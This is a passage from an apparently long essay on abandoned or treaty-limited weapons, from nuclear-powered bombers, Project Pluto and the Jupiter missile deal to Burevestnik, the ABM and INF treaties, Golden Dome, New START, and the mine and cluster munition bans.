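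The missile's funding is less secure. The administration requested no money for it in 2027 and relied on the money from 2025. ExchangeMonitor's *Fischer criticizes lack of SLCM-N funding, discourages reconciliation process* (2026) reports that Senator Deb Fischer, a Republican, warned that the gap could make the navy miss the 2032 deadline. The head of the agency that builds the warhead said it was ahead of schedule and that he expected to request money for 2028.

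Mauroni expects the Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027 to cancel the missile. They may, but Democrats also controlled both houses in December 2022, when Congress gave the missile $25 million against the wishes of a Democratic president.

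## Nuclear-powered bombers and missiles, and the first ballistic missiles

Strategic nuclear weapons are meant for targets in an enemy's homeland, usually thousands of miles away. In the 1950s nobody knew which delivery system would reach them best, so the United States paid for several at once. It gave up a nuclear-powered bomber and a nuclear-powered cruise missile before either had flown, and it retired its first ballistic missiles after a few years in service. The main reason was the arrival of two better missiles, Minuteman and Polaris, which were quick to fire and hard for the Soviet Union to destroy. An agreement with Moscow played a part only in the removal of the Jupiter missiles, which American officials already considered obsolete.

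### The nuclear-powered aircraft

Work on the nuclear-powered bomber began in 1946, when no American bomber in service could fly from the United States to the Soviet Union and back. A kilogram of uranium-235 can release as much heat as nearly 2,000 tons of jet fuel, so a bomber with a reactor might stay in the air for days.

An ordinary jet engine compresses air, heats it by burning fuel and blasts it out of the back. General Electric wanted to heat the air by passing it straight through the reactor core. This "direct cycle" was simple but made the exhaust radioactive. Pratt & Whitney worked on an "indirect cycle", in which liquid metal would carry the heat from the reactor to the engine. This design allowed a smaller reactor but needed a new alloy and a coolant that nobody had used in a reactor.

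Either aircraft also had to shield its crew from radiation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pluto* (1964) put the weight of the shielding at more than 100,000 pounds, more than a B-52 bomber can carry in bombs.

In 1955 the Air Force flew a B-36 bomber carrying a small working reactor to study the radiation, though the reactor did not power the engines. In ground tests in Idaho that ended in January 1961, the programme's engineers started two jet engines and ran them on nuclear heat alone.

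But the military never settled what the aircraft was for. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, describes how plans repeatedly switched between basic research and a rush to build a weapon. In June 1959 the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the aircraft had great potential but they could not state a military requirement for it. The next month the Pentagon's research director complained that the programme had spent most of its $900 million looking for short cuts to an early flight. The programme was still at least four years away from an aircraft that could "just barely fly". Another Pentagon study found that nuclear aircraft would be little better than ones that burned ordinary fuel.

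There was also nowhere to fly it. The Air Force had planned a runway at the government's reactor testing station in Idaho and spent about $780,000 designing the base. But the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the site, decided in December 1958 not to allow flights from any of its installations. One review group thought the aircraft would need a base on a coast or an island.

Fear of a Soviet lead helped sustain funding. According to *The US Air Force's Bid to Develop Nuclear-Powered Aircraft*, the magazine *Aviation Week* reported in late 1958 that the Soviet Union had flown an atomic-powered bomber, and the American program's budget briefly rose. The report was wrong. The Soviet Union flew a bomber with a reactor on board in 1961, but the reactor did not power the aircraft.

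President John F. Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961. It had cost $1.04 billion over 15 years, and he told Congress that the first experimental flight would cost at least another billion. He thought the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future was still "very remote". Several manufacturers protested loudly, according to Time's *Grounded by the Budget*, and more than 7,000 of their employees were working on the project when it ended.

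Ballistic missiles made the nuclear-powered bomber less attractive, but ordinary bombers refueled in the air had already largely solved the range problem that justified the project in 1946. In January 1957 three B-52s flew around the world nonstop in about 45 hours, refueling from tanker aircraft. The nuclear-powered bomber is an imperfect example of a weapon displaced by a better one, because it might have failed even without a competitor.

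### Project Pluto

Project Pluto is a better example, because its engine worked. The project aimed to build a cruise missile that would fly at three times the speed of sound, as low as 500 feet, and drop several nuclear bombs on separate targets. It would have no crew to shield and would never need to land.

The missile's engine was a ramjet, which has no compressor and relies on its forward speed to compress the incoming air. Rocket boosters would therefore have to launch the missile before the reactor could take over. The air would then pass through thousands of narrow channels in the reactor, expand as it heated and rush out the back. The reactor had to run at about 2,500 degrees Fahrenheit, hot enough to weaken even special alloys, so the designers used a ceramic, beryllium oxide, and had to find ways to stop it cracking under heat and vibration.

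Engineers first ran a reactor of this kind, Tory II-A, for a few seconds in Nevada in May 1961. Three years later they ran the larger Tory II-C at full power for five minutes. It produced 513 megawatts and the equivalent of more than 35,000 pounds of thrust. To simulate flight at Mach 3, they stored compressed air in 25 miles of oil-well pipe, then heated it and forced about a ton of it through the reactor every second.

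The government cancelled Pluto on 1 July 1964, about six weeks after this success. The project had cost $260 million, according to the Nevada National Security Site (2023), where the tests took place.

The successful test helped Pluto's opponents in Congress. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had long supported the project, was tired of paying for ground tests and wanted the Pentagon either to fly the missile or to drop it. A flight-test programme would have cost $200 million to $500 million. In June the House Appropriations Committee said the engine had now been shown to work, but the military had no requirement for it. The committee left $1 million to put the project into storage.

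The Pentagon did not want the Pluto missile because it expected its ballistic missiles to remain safe from attack for many years. Ballistic missiles were also much faster. At 2,300 miles an hour, Pluto would have needed more than two hours to cover 5,000 miles, while a ballistic missile takes about half an hour.

Air & Space Forces Magazine thought this was a mistake. It estimated that 100 of the missiles would cost less than $1 billion and have as much striking power as 60 Polaris submarines. Both estimates were guesses about a missile that had never flown, and the United States already had enough nuclear weapons to destroy Soviet cities several times over. The magazine's better argument was that an effective defence against ballistic missiles would threaten all of them at once, including the new types on offer, but would not stop a missile that flew close to the ground.

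The other objection was the danger to people beneath the flight path. According to the Nevada site, Pluto would "deafen, flatten, and irradiate" them before it dropped a bomb, and some in the military worried about the danger to American allies. Chapman University's *Project Pluto* adds that officials considered the weapon too provocative. Air & Space Forces Magazine repeated a claim that engineers had reduced the leak of radioactive particles to a harmless level, but no flight ever tested this, and the reduction did not address the noise or the risk of a crash.

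The hazard was probably not the deciding reason. The appropriations committee's stated objection was the lack of a military requirement, and a government that badly wanted the weapon could have tested it over a remote ocean. Still, the danger made testing expensive and unpleasant when Minuteman and Polaris had already left little reason to do it.

### Atlas, Thor and Jupiter

The first American ballistic missiles were retired much sooner than their builders expected. Atlas could reach the Soviet Union from the United States. Thor and Jupiter had a range of only about 1,500 miles, so the United States based them in allied countries.

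| Missile | Where it stood | Fuel | First in service | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | United States, at first above ground | Liquid | 1959 | 1965 |
| Thor | Britain, above ground | Liquid | 1959 | 1963 |
| Jupiter | Italy and Turkey, above ground | Liquid | 1960 | 1963 |
| Polaris | American submarines | Solid | 1960 | 1981 |
| Minuteman | United States, in silos | Solid | 1962 | Later versions still in service |

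Atlas, Thor and Jupiter burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which boils at minus 183 degrees Celsius. Crews could not leave the oxygen in the missile for long, so they had to pump it in just before launch. Getting a missile ready took about 15 minutes, and a Soviet missile fired at Turkey could arrive sooner. American radar might give about 15 minutes' warning of an attack on the United States, so the president would have almost no time to decide.

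Slow fuelling would have mattered less if the missiles could have survived an attack. A one-megaton explosion could wreck an unprotected missile four miles away, but it had to go off within roughly half a mile to destroy a Minuteman in its underground silo. A bomb could therefore land anywhere in an area about 64 times as large and still destroy the unprotected missile. Early Soviet missiles often missed by more than a mile, so they were accurate enough to destroy an unprotected Jupiter but usually not a Minuteman.

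The Air Force tried to fix these faults in Atlas by putting the last version in silos, but a lift had to raise each fuelled missile to the surface before it could fire. Minuteman was stored with its solid fuel already inside, and a crew could launch it from the silo in about a minute. A Polaris submarine carried 16 missiles and was very hard to find.

The problem was the liquid oxygen, not liquid fuel in general. Titan II, another American missile, used liquids that could stay in its tanks for long periods, and it remained in service until 1987. Atlas remained useful as a space launcher. One carried the astronaut John Glenn into orbit in 1962, and the Air Force later used retired Atlas missiles to launch satellites.

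A missile that probably can't survive an attack is worth most to a government that fires first. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State*, sent to the American embassy in London before Turkish crews had taken over any Jupiters, warned that the missiles were so vulnerable that they were useful only for striking first. In a serious crisis, the Soviet Union might feel forced to destroy them before anyone could launch them. With better missiles available, the United States had two reasons to remove the old ones, which added little to its strength and might help to start a war.

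### The bargain over Cuba

The United States kept the Jupiters in Turkey for political reasons. NATO had agreed to take American missiles in December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik and showed that its rockets were powerful enough to reach America. By 1961 American officials were considering cancelling the Turkish deployment. Turkey objected, and Kennedy did not want to look weak after a hostile meeting with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna. He let the deployment go ahead, and Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, holds him partly responsible for the missiles being there.

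In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Within days, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the United States would probably have to give up its own missiles in Turkey and Italy to negotiate a Soviet withdrawal. On 27 October Khrushchev publicly demanded the removal of the missiles in Turkey.

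That evening the president's brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The United States promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. Robert Kennedy also privately told Dobrynin that the United States would remove the Jupiters from Turkey in four or five months, but that Moscow must not disclose this.

The two men recorded this differently. In his memo, Kennedy (1962) wrote that there could be no deal of any kind, and someone crossed out by hand the sentence mentioning the four or five months. Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin*, reported three days later that Kennedy had confirmed an "understanding" on the bases and wanted no link with Cuba mentioned. Dobrynin's version fits later events better. Theodore Sorensen, a White House adviser, admitted in 1989 that he had edited Robert Kennedy's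 memoir of the crisis to hide the agreement.

According to Burr and Nuti in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, only nine American officials knew of the deal at the time. Everyone else heard that the United States was modernising NATO's forces by replacing obsolete Jupiters with Polaris submarines, which was a good cover story because it was true. The Pentagon planned to assign three submarines to the Mediterranean. Together they could carry 48 missiles, compared with 30 Jupiters in Italy and 15 in Turkey.

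Some officials thought the Jupiters still had military value. General Lauris Norstad, the departing commander of American forces in Europe, said that removing them would weaken the country's nuclear capability. In a paper of 9 November 1962, since published by the National Security Archive, the State Department called them obsolescent and vulnerable but still a military asset.

The Turkish government valued the Jupiters more highly, as proof that the United States would defend it. When American officials suggested Polaris submarines instead in 1961, the Turks answered that as long as the missiles were there, the Americans would be too. A submarine somewhere under the Mediterranean did not offer the same reassurance. In March 1963 the United States won over Turkey's generals by promising more military aid (National Security Archive, 2023). It also agreed to send a Polaris submarine to the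 port of Izmir, where people could see it. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963.

The historian Philip Nash calls the exchange the first arms reduction agreement of the Cold War, because both sides dismantled nuclear missiles that were ready for use. For the United States, the agreement was shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because it would probably have given up the Jupiters within a few years anyway. Britain had already agreed to give up its Thors, which had the same faults. The bargain gave the United States a deadline and a reason to overrule its allies' objections.

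Khrushchev gave up more. He had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, so the ones in Cuba were valuable to him. Fear of an American attack seems to have made him decide to withdraw them before he learned of Robert Kennedy's promise about Turkey, so the promise may have made his retreat easier without causing it.

The Jupiters were useful in the bargain because the two governments valued them differently. In the earlier model's terms, Polaris had made V small for the United States, but R, the harm to the rival, remained large because fifteen nuclear missiles near the Soviet border still frightened Moscow. A government in that position can get something in return for a weapon it no longer needs, if it acts before the rival stops caring.

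### Burevestnik

Nuclear propulsion returned in March 2018, when President Putin announced the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that also carries a nuclear warhead. He presented it as one of several weapons that would get past American missile defences.

The Burevestnik's tests went badly at first. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (Hecla and Kemp, 2026) cites reports of more than a dozen failed launches before 2020, though American intelligence considered at least two of them partial successes. In August 2019 an explosion killed at least five Russian nuclear specialists at Nyonoksa on the White Sea. Hecla and Kemp think the specialists were recovering a test missile when its reactor restarted. Officials detected short-lived fission products in a nearby city, which supports this explanation.

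Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, told Putin that a Burevestnik flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October 2025. Reuters' *Russia tested new nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile* (2025) reported that Putin would move towards deploying it. Norwegian officials confirmed that a test had taken place in the Russian Arctic and that the missile had flown much longer than before, but gave no distance. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (2025) reported that Russia also announced a test of the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, on 29 October.

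Hecla and Kemp, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated the missile's size from Russian videos by comparing it with objects in the factory, such as a fire extinguisher. They calculate that it is about 9.5 metres long and needs about 4.3 megawatts to cruise, less than 1 percent of what the Tory II-C produced. Its shape suggests that it flies below the speed of sound. A ramjet would work poorly at that speed, so the engine is almost certainly a turbojet, probably with air passing directly through the reactor. The missile is more like an American design study for a nuclear-powered Snark cruise missile than like Pluto.

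Michigan Public's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026), which includes an interview with Hecla, gives a likely speed of about 575 miles an hour. Gerasimov's figures imply about 580, so his account is at least consistent with the model.

The engine also leaves a radioactive trail. Hecla and Kemp calculate that neutrons from the reactor would create at least 5 terabecquerels of radioactive gas for each megawatt-hour of flight. A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second. At 4.3 megawatts, a 15-hour flight would create more than 300 terabecquerels, mostly argon-41, which loses half its radioactivity every 1.8 hours. This total excludes material that leaks from the fuel or wears off the engine, which could be much more dangerous and last much longer.

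Russia's interest in such a weapon stems from the weakness that Air & Space Forces Magazine noted in 1964. Ballistic missiles displaced Pluto partly because nobody could shoot them down. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has since built interceptors designed to hit warheads in space. These cannot hit a cruise missile flying close to the ground. The Burevestnik could also take a long route around American radars and arrive from an unexpected direction, which ordinary cruise missiles often lack the fuel to do.

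To see how good defences would need to be to justify the switch, suppose that a given sum buys enough ballistic missiles to deliver ten warheads if there is no defence, or enough Burevestniks to deliver four. Ballistic missiles remain the better purchase until the defence stops more than 60 percent of their warheads. American interceptors could not stop nearly that share of an arsenal as large as Russia's. But if a future system stopped 90 percent, the ballistic missiles would deliver only one warhead, while the Burevestniks would still deliver four. A planner who worried mainly about that outcome might buy a few Burevestniks as insurance, even if such a system was unlikely.

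The Burevestnik is not very good insurance, however. Hecla and Kemp find nothing in its design that would make it harder for radar to detect than an ordinary cruise missile, and its size may make it easier. It is also slow enough for existing defences to shoot down, whereas Pluto was to rely on its speed for protection. Putin said in November 2025 that Russia had begun work on nuclear-powered missiles that would fly at more than three times the speed of sound, roughly the speed Pluto's designers intended.

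Hecla and Kemp think Russia also wants the missile for prestige and to frighten its opponents. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile expert at Middlebury College, told Michigan Public that it was "kind of useless" as a weapon. Hecla suggested that someone in the Russian nuclear industry may simply have persuaded Putin to pay for it, or that its reactor might be a step towards surveillance drones that could fly for weeks. Such drones would use nuclear power for a different role from the one that ballistic missiles took over in the 1960s.

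## Missile defences and intermediate-range missiles

The American interceptors that Russia designed the Burevestnik to avoid would have been illegal before 2002. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 forbade the United States and the Soviet Union to defend their whole territory against long-range missiles. In 1987 the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of land-based missiles. Each treaty lasted about 30 years and ended when the United States left. The missile defences of 1972 worked badly, but many of the missiles banned in 1987 were new and very effective.

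### Why interceptors were easy to overwhelm

A warhead from a long-range missile falls towards its target at about four miles a second. In the 1960s engineers could not build an interceptor accurate enough to hit such a warhead, so they gave interceptors nuclear warheads, which only had to explode nearby. The American system's Spartan interceptor carried a five-megaton warhead for attacking targets above the atmosphere, and its smaller Sprint interceptor had a few seconds to intercept any that got through.

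Decoys made warheads much harder to intercept. In space there is no air to slow a light object, so a metal-coated balloon travels alongside a real warhead and can look the same on radar. The atmosphere eventually separates the balloons from the warhead, but a defence that waits for this can protect only a small area. The defence's own nuclear explosions might also blind its radars.

Suppose an interceptor stops its target half the time, and one failure does not make another more likely. Firing four at each warhead stops about 94 percent of them, so 100 interceptors are enough for 25 warheads. If each warhead travels with four convincing balloon decoys, the same 100 interceptors are enough for only five. The defender would need 400 more interceptors to cover 25 warheads again, while the attacker would need only 100 balloons.

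From 1970 the United States also put several warheads on each missile, partly to get past Soviet defences. A Poseidon submarine carried 16 missiles with about ten warheads each, so one submarine could send about 160 warheads at a city defended by 100 interceptors.

### The ABM Treaty and Safeguard

President Lyndon Johnson approved a light missile defence of American cities in 1967, officially to guard against a Chinese attack. Residents of Boston, Chicago and Seattle objected to having nuclear missiles near their homes. In 1969 President Richard Nixon replaced the plan with Safeguard, which would mainly protect missile silos and bomber bases. Brookings, a US think tank, puts Safeguard's expected cost at $10.3 billion and notes that the Senate approved the first phase only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie.

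The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972. According to NTI, it allowed each country two sites at least 1,300 kilometres apart, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each site could have no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, and the United States kept the Safeguard site it was building in North Dakota.

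The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. There were no inspectors, and each side relied on satellites and other intelligence to check that the other complied. This worked fairly well because a missile defence needed enormous radars that took years to build. In 1983 American satellites spotted one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down.

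The North Dakota site became fully operational on 1 October 1975. The House Appropriations Committee recommended closing it the same day, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*, and both houses had voted to do so by November. President Gerald Ford signed the bill on 9 February 1976. Some of Safeguard's missiles had been on alert since April 1975, so the popular story that it worked for one day is slightly inaccurate.

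Safeguard had cost nearly $6 billion by then, but its 100 interceptors protected only 150 of the country's 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union was starting to deploy missiles with several warheads, and about a dozen of the largest could carry more warheads than the site had interceptors. An attacker could also aim first at the radars, and the interceptors were useless without them.

The decision was less sudden than it appears from the dates. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had told the Army in 1973 to plan for reduced operations, and Brookings reports that Army officials had decided before the site was finished to shut it down in July 1976. Congress kept the long-range radar. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1976* (1977) records that the Army modified it to warn of attacks and assess them, which did not require shooting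 anything down.

### How much the treaty held back

The United States closed the one site it was allowed, so it probably did not want the twelve in the original Safeguard plan. Congress had also refused to pay for a site around Washington while the treaty still permitted one. In the earlier model, this means V was below S, and the United States would have kept to the limit without a treaty.

That judgement applies to 1975, and the treaty may have mattered more in 1972. The United States had begun building a second Safeguard site in Montana and stopped because of the agreement. But Nixon's officials had persuaded doubtful senators to keep funding Safeguard partly by arguing that American negotiators needed something to trade in the talks. Without the negotiations, Congress might have ended the programme sooner.

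The treaty became a constraint again after March 1983, when President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. In 1985 his administration claimed that the treaty allowed it to test space-based weapons. Congress disagreed and withheld money for tests that the traditional reading of the treaty prohibited. But the technology was years from being useful, so the treaty probably delayed some experiments rather than a working defence.

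The preamble to the treaty stated that limiting defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons. Yet over the next 15 years both countries added thousands of warheads to their long-range missiles, though they might have added more if each had faced a large defence.

### American withdrawal

By 2001 the American government was worried about enemies with far fewer missiles than Russia. North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and a defence that Russia could easily overwhelm might still stop a handful of North Korean missiles. Interceptors had also improved enough to destroy a warhead by colliding with it, without a nuclear explosion. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left six months later, as the treaty allowed.

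According to *US ballistic missile defenses, 2019*, Russia and China warned that they would take countermeasures if American defences became too capable. The Bush and Obama administrations replied that the defences were not meant to defeat Russian or Chinese missiles. Russia's immediate response was mild. It abandoned START II, which had never taken effect, but it had just signed another agreement to cut long-range warheads. The Burevestnik and the other weapons Putin described as answers to American defences appeared 16 years later.

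By the early 2020s the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for use against long-range missiles, fewer than half the number the treaty had allowed at one site. It had left the treaty to build a different kind of defence, one that would cover the whole country against a small attack and so did not need many interceptors. The interceptors have hit a little over half of their targets in tests. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) puts American spending on missile defence over seven decades at more than $500 billion, and says no system has been shown to be able to stop even one long-range missile under the conditions of a real nuclear attack.

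### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger defence, now called Golden Dome, against missiles of every kind from any enemy. The order explicitly included "peer" adversaries, which ended the old assurance to Russia and China. Trump said it would cost $175 billion and be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029, according to PBS's *Trump's Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

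The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) produced that headline figure in May 2026, when it estimated the 20-year cost of a system matching the order. About 60 percent of the money would go on interceptors in space, which would try to hit a missile while its engines were still burning, before it could release warheads and decoys. The engines burn for only a few minutes, and satellites in low orbits circle the earth continuously, so at any given moment most of the interceptors would be too far away to reach the missile in time.

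Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that the system would need 7,800 satellites to stop up to ten long-range missiles launched at nearly the same time. Each satellite would cost $22 million and last five years, so one set would cost about $172 billion and the United States would have to buy four sets in 20 years. An enemy that could launch 20 missiles together would defeat the satellites, and a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm the whole system, including its ground-based interceptors.

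General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years and says that outsiders have misunderstood its largely secret design. Both figures may be right, because he seems to be building a smaller system. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), he said in September that its priorities were an attack by a "rogue nation" and a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The first stage would link existing defences by 2028, and the second would add new technology by 2035. Twelve companies developing space interceptors have passed ground tests, and flight tests will begin in 2027.

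Even the smaller aim is difficult. Lamb and Grego cite estimates that a limited Russian or Chinese strike, meant to coerce the United States, might involve a dozen missiles carrying 60 warheads. North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 missiles with decoys. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) finds that Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures to space-based interceptors. Reusable rockets have made satellites much cheaper to launch than in Reagan's time, but they do not change the number needed in orbit for each missile that might be stopped.

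Money is now a problem too. For 2027 the administration asked for about $17 billion for Golden Dome through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets a majority party pass spending without the other party's votes. Senate appropriators cut this request in November (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026). Their bill instead provides $9.4 billion in ordinary funding. The White House wants permission to spend $5 billion more under a stopgap budget, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* (2026). The programme's deputy director maintains that work is on track, using money from 2026 (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

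### A ban on missiles that both sides wanted

Intermediate-range missiles cannot fly between the American mainland and most of Russia, but they can reach much of Europe from either side. The Jupiters that the United States gave up in 1963 were intermediate-range missiles. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying a far better one, the SS-20. It carried three warheads, and because it used solid fuel and moved by truck, NATO could not easily destroy it before launch.

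In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 new American missiles in Europe, starting in 1983, and also offered to negotiate. The missiles comprised 464 cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles. The Pershing IIs could reach the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes and land within a few dozen metres of their targets. Soviet leaders feared that a surprise attack could destroy their command posts before they had time to react.

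In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment of intermediate-range missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. Moscow would have had to destroy hundreds of working missiles, while NATO would have given up missiles it had not yet installed. Some American officials expected Moscow to refuse. It refused, and its negotiators walked out when the first American missiles arrived in 1983.

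Gorbachev eventually accepted the idea and dropped his demand that Reagan also limit missile defences. The two men signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. These included 654 SS-20s, 234 Pershing IIs and 443 American cruise missiles.

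The treaty covered missiles and launchers, not nuclear warheads, and the United States reused some of the Pershing warheads in bombs. But destroying the missiles was still a sacrifice. Soviet generals particularly resented losing the SS-23, a new missile whose range they put at only 400 kilometres. Each government valued its own missiles but feared the other side's more, so in the model V − S was positive but smaller than R.

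### Inspectors at the factory gate

The two sides allowed inspections that the Soviet Union had refused for decades. Inspectors checked each country's declared stocks, watched the missiles being burned, crushed or blown up, and visited former bases at short notice. The right to inspect lasted until 2001, ten years after the last missile was destroyed.

A complete ban was easier to check than a limit, because a single SS-20 found after 1991 would have proved a violation of the treaty. If each side had been allowed 100 missiles, an inspector who found one would have had to count the others to know whether the limit had been exceeded.

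The hardest case was a factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals. It had assembled the SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a legal long-range missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. American inspectors therefore lived in the town for 13 years and watched what left the plant. They could X-ray a missile inside its canister. Soviet inspectors lived near a plant in Utah that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

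This was far more intrusive than anything in the ABM Treaty, which suggests that each government thought the other might gain a lot by cheating. But the inspectors could visit only the places the treaty listed, so finding a secret factory would still have depended on spies and satellites.

### Why the INF Treaty ended

Russia complained about the treaty long before the United States left it. In 2007 Putin called it unfair because several of Russia's neighbours could build missiles that Russia could not. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. American intelligence concluded that Russia had first flown the missile a long way from a fixed launcher, which was legal when testing a missile for ships, and then a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Together, the two tests allowed Russia to develop a missile that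 the treaty banned.

Russia denied this and in January 2019 put the range at 480 kilometres, just under the limit. It also accused the United States of cheating, because launchers at an American missile defence base in Romania resembled ones that fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. By then, no inspectors had the right to settle either dispute. The American charge now looks much stronger than the Russian one. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and a Ukrainian official said one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

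The United States also wanted to leave because of China, which had never joined the treaty. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 percent of China's land-based missiles would have broken the treaty's limits. The United States could not put such missiles in Asia while it remained in the treaty, even if Russia complied fully. John Bolton, who pushed for withdrawal as Trump's national security adviser, had argued for leaving in 2011, three years before the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty.

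Opponents of withdrawal replied that ships and aircraft could carry similar missiles without breaking the treaty. They were right, which also makes the treaty a little less impressive. In 2015, Russian warships in the Caspian Sea fired cruise missiles at Syria from about 1,500 kilometres away without breaching it. But launchers on land are cheaper than ships, easier to hide than airfields and able to stay in place for months, and both militaries evidently wanted them.

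The United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and left on 2 August. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched Tomahawk, using the type of launcher that Russia had complained about. In April 2024 it took a mobile launcher for Tomahawks to the Philippines, and that July it announced plans to start deploying long-range missiles in Germany in 2026. Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. In August 2025 it dropped its remaining promise not to deploy such missiles, and in December it announced that the Oreshnik was in service in Belarus.

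This rush suggests that the INF Treaty had held back weapons that both sides wanted. After the ABM Treaty ended, by contrast, the United States built fewer interceptors than the old limit had allowed, though the treaty would not have permitted their type or purpose. The two treaties lasted about as long as each other, but the INF Treaty did much more to restrain the two sides. Neither survived once a government wanted the forbidden weapon more than the limit. Russia seems to have wanted both its own missile and a continued limit on American ones, which would explain why it cheated for years instead of leaving.

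### The end of New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It permitted only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. The treaty allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits.

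Putin offered to keep observing New START's main limits while the two countries negotiated a replacement. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Trump turned this down and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal agreement to do nothing drastic for six months. That period passed without negotiations. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

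Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. In 2025 outside experts estimated that China had about 600 warheads, compared with roughly 4,000 each in the American and Russian military stockpiles.

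Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, wants all three countries, along with Britain and France, to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles. The United States and Russia could add warheads fairly quickly, because many of their missiles carry fewer than they can hold. If they do, New START was probably preventing them from doing something they wanted to do. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether warheads have been added, because the treaty's inspectors no longer count those on individual missiles and satellite images don't show what is inside the nose cone.

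## Landmines and cluster munitions

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, pulls its tripwire or comes close. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets, some of which fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. Both weapons can kill farmers and children long after a war has ended. Most countries gave up anti-personnel mines under a 1997 treaty, and more than a hundred gave up cluster munitions under a 2008 treaty. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, and within a year it and four other countries had left the mine treaty, all because of the threat from Russia.

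### What the treaties ban

Members of the 1997 Ottawa Convention promise never to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, though they may keep a few mines for training. The ban covers only mines that a person sets off, so armies may still lay anti-vehicle mines. Some weapons are legal or illegal depending on what triggers them. Russia's MON-50, which sprays about 500 steel fragments in one direction, would be legal if a soldier fired it by remote control but not if a tripwire set it off.

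The Convention on Cluster Munitions has similar prohibitions and gives members eight years to destroy their stocks. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, can find a single target and can destroy or disable itself electronically. Germany, France and Sweden could therefore keep artillery shells that release two submunitions over enemy tanks.

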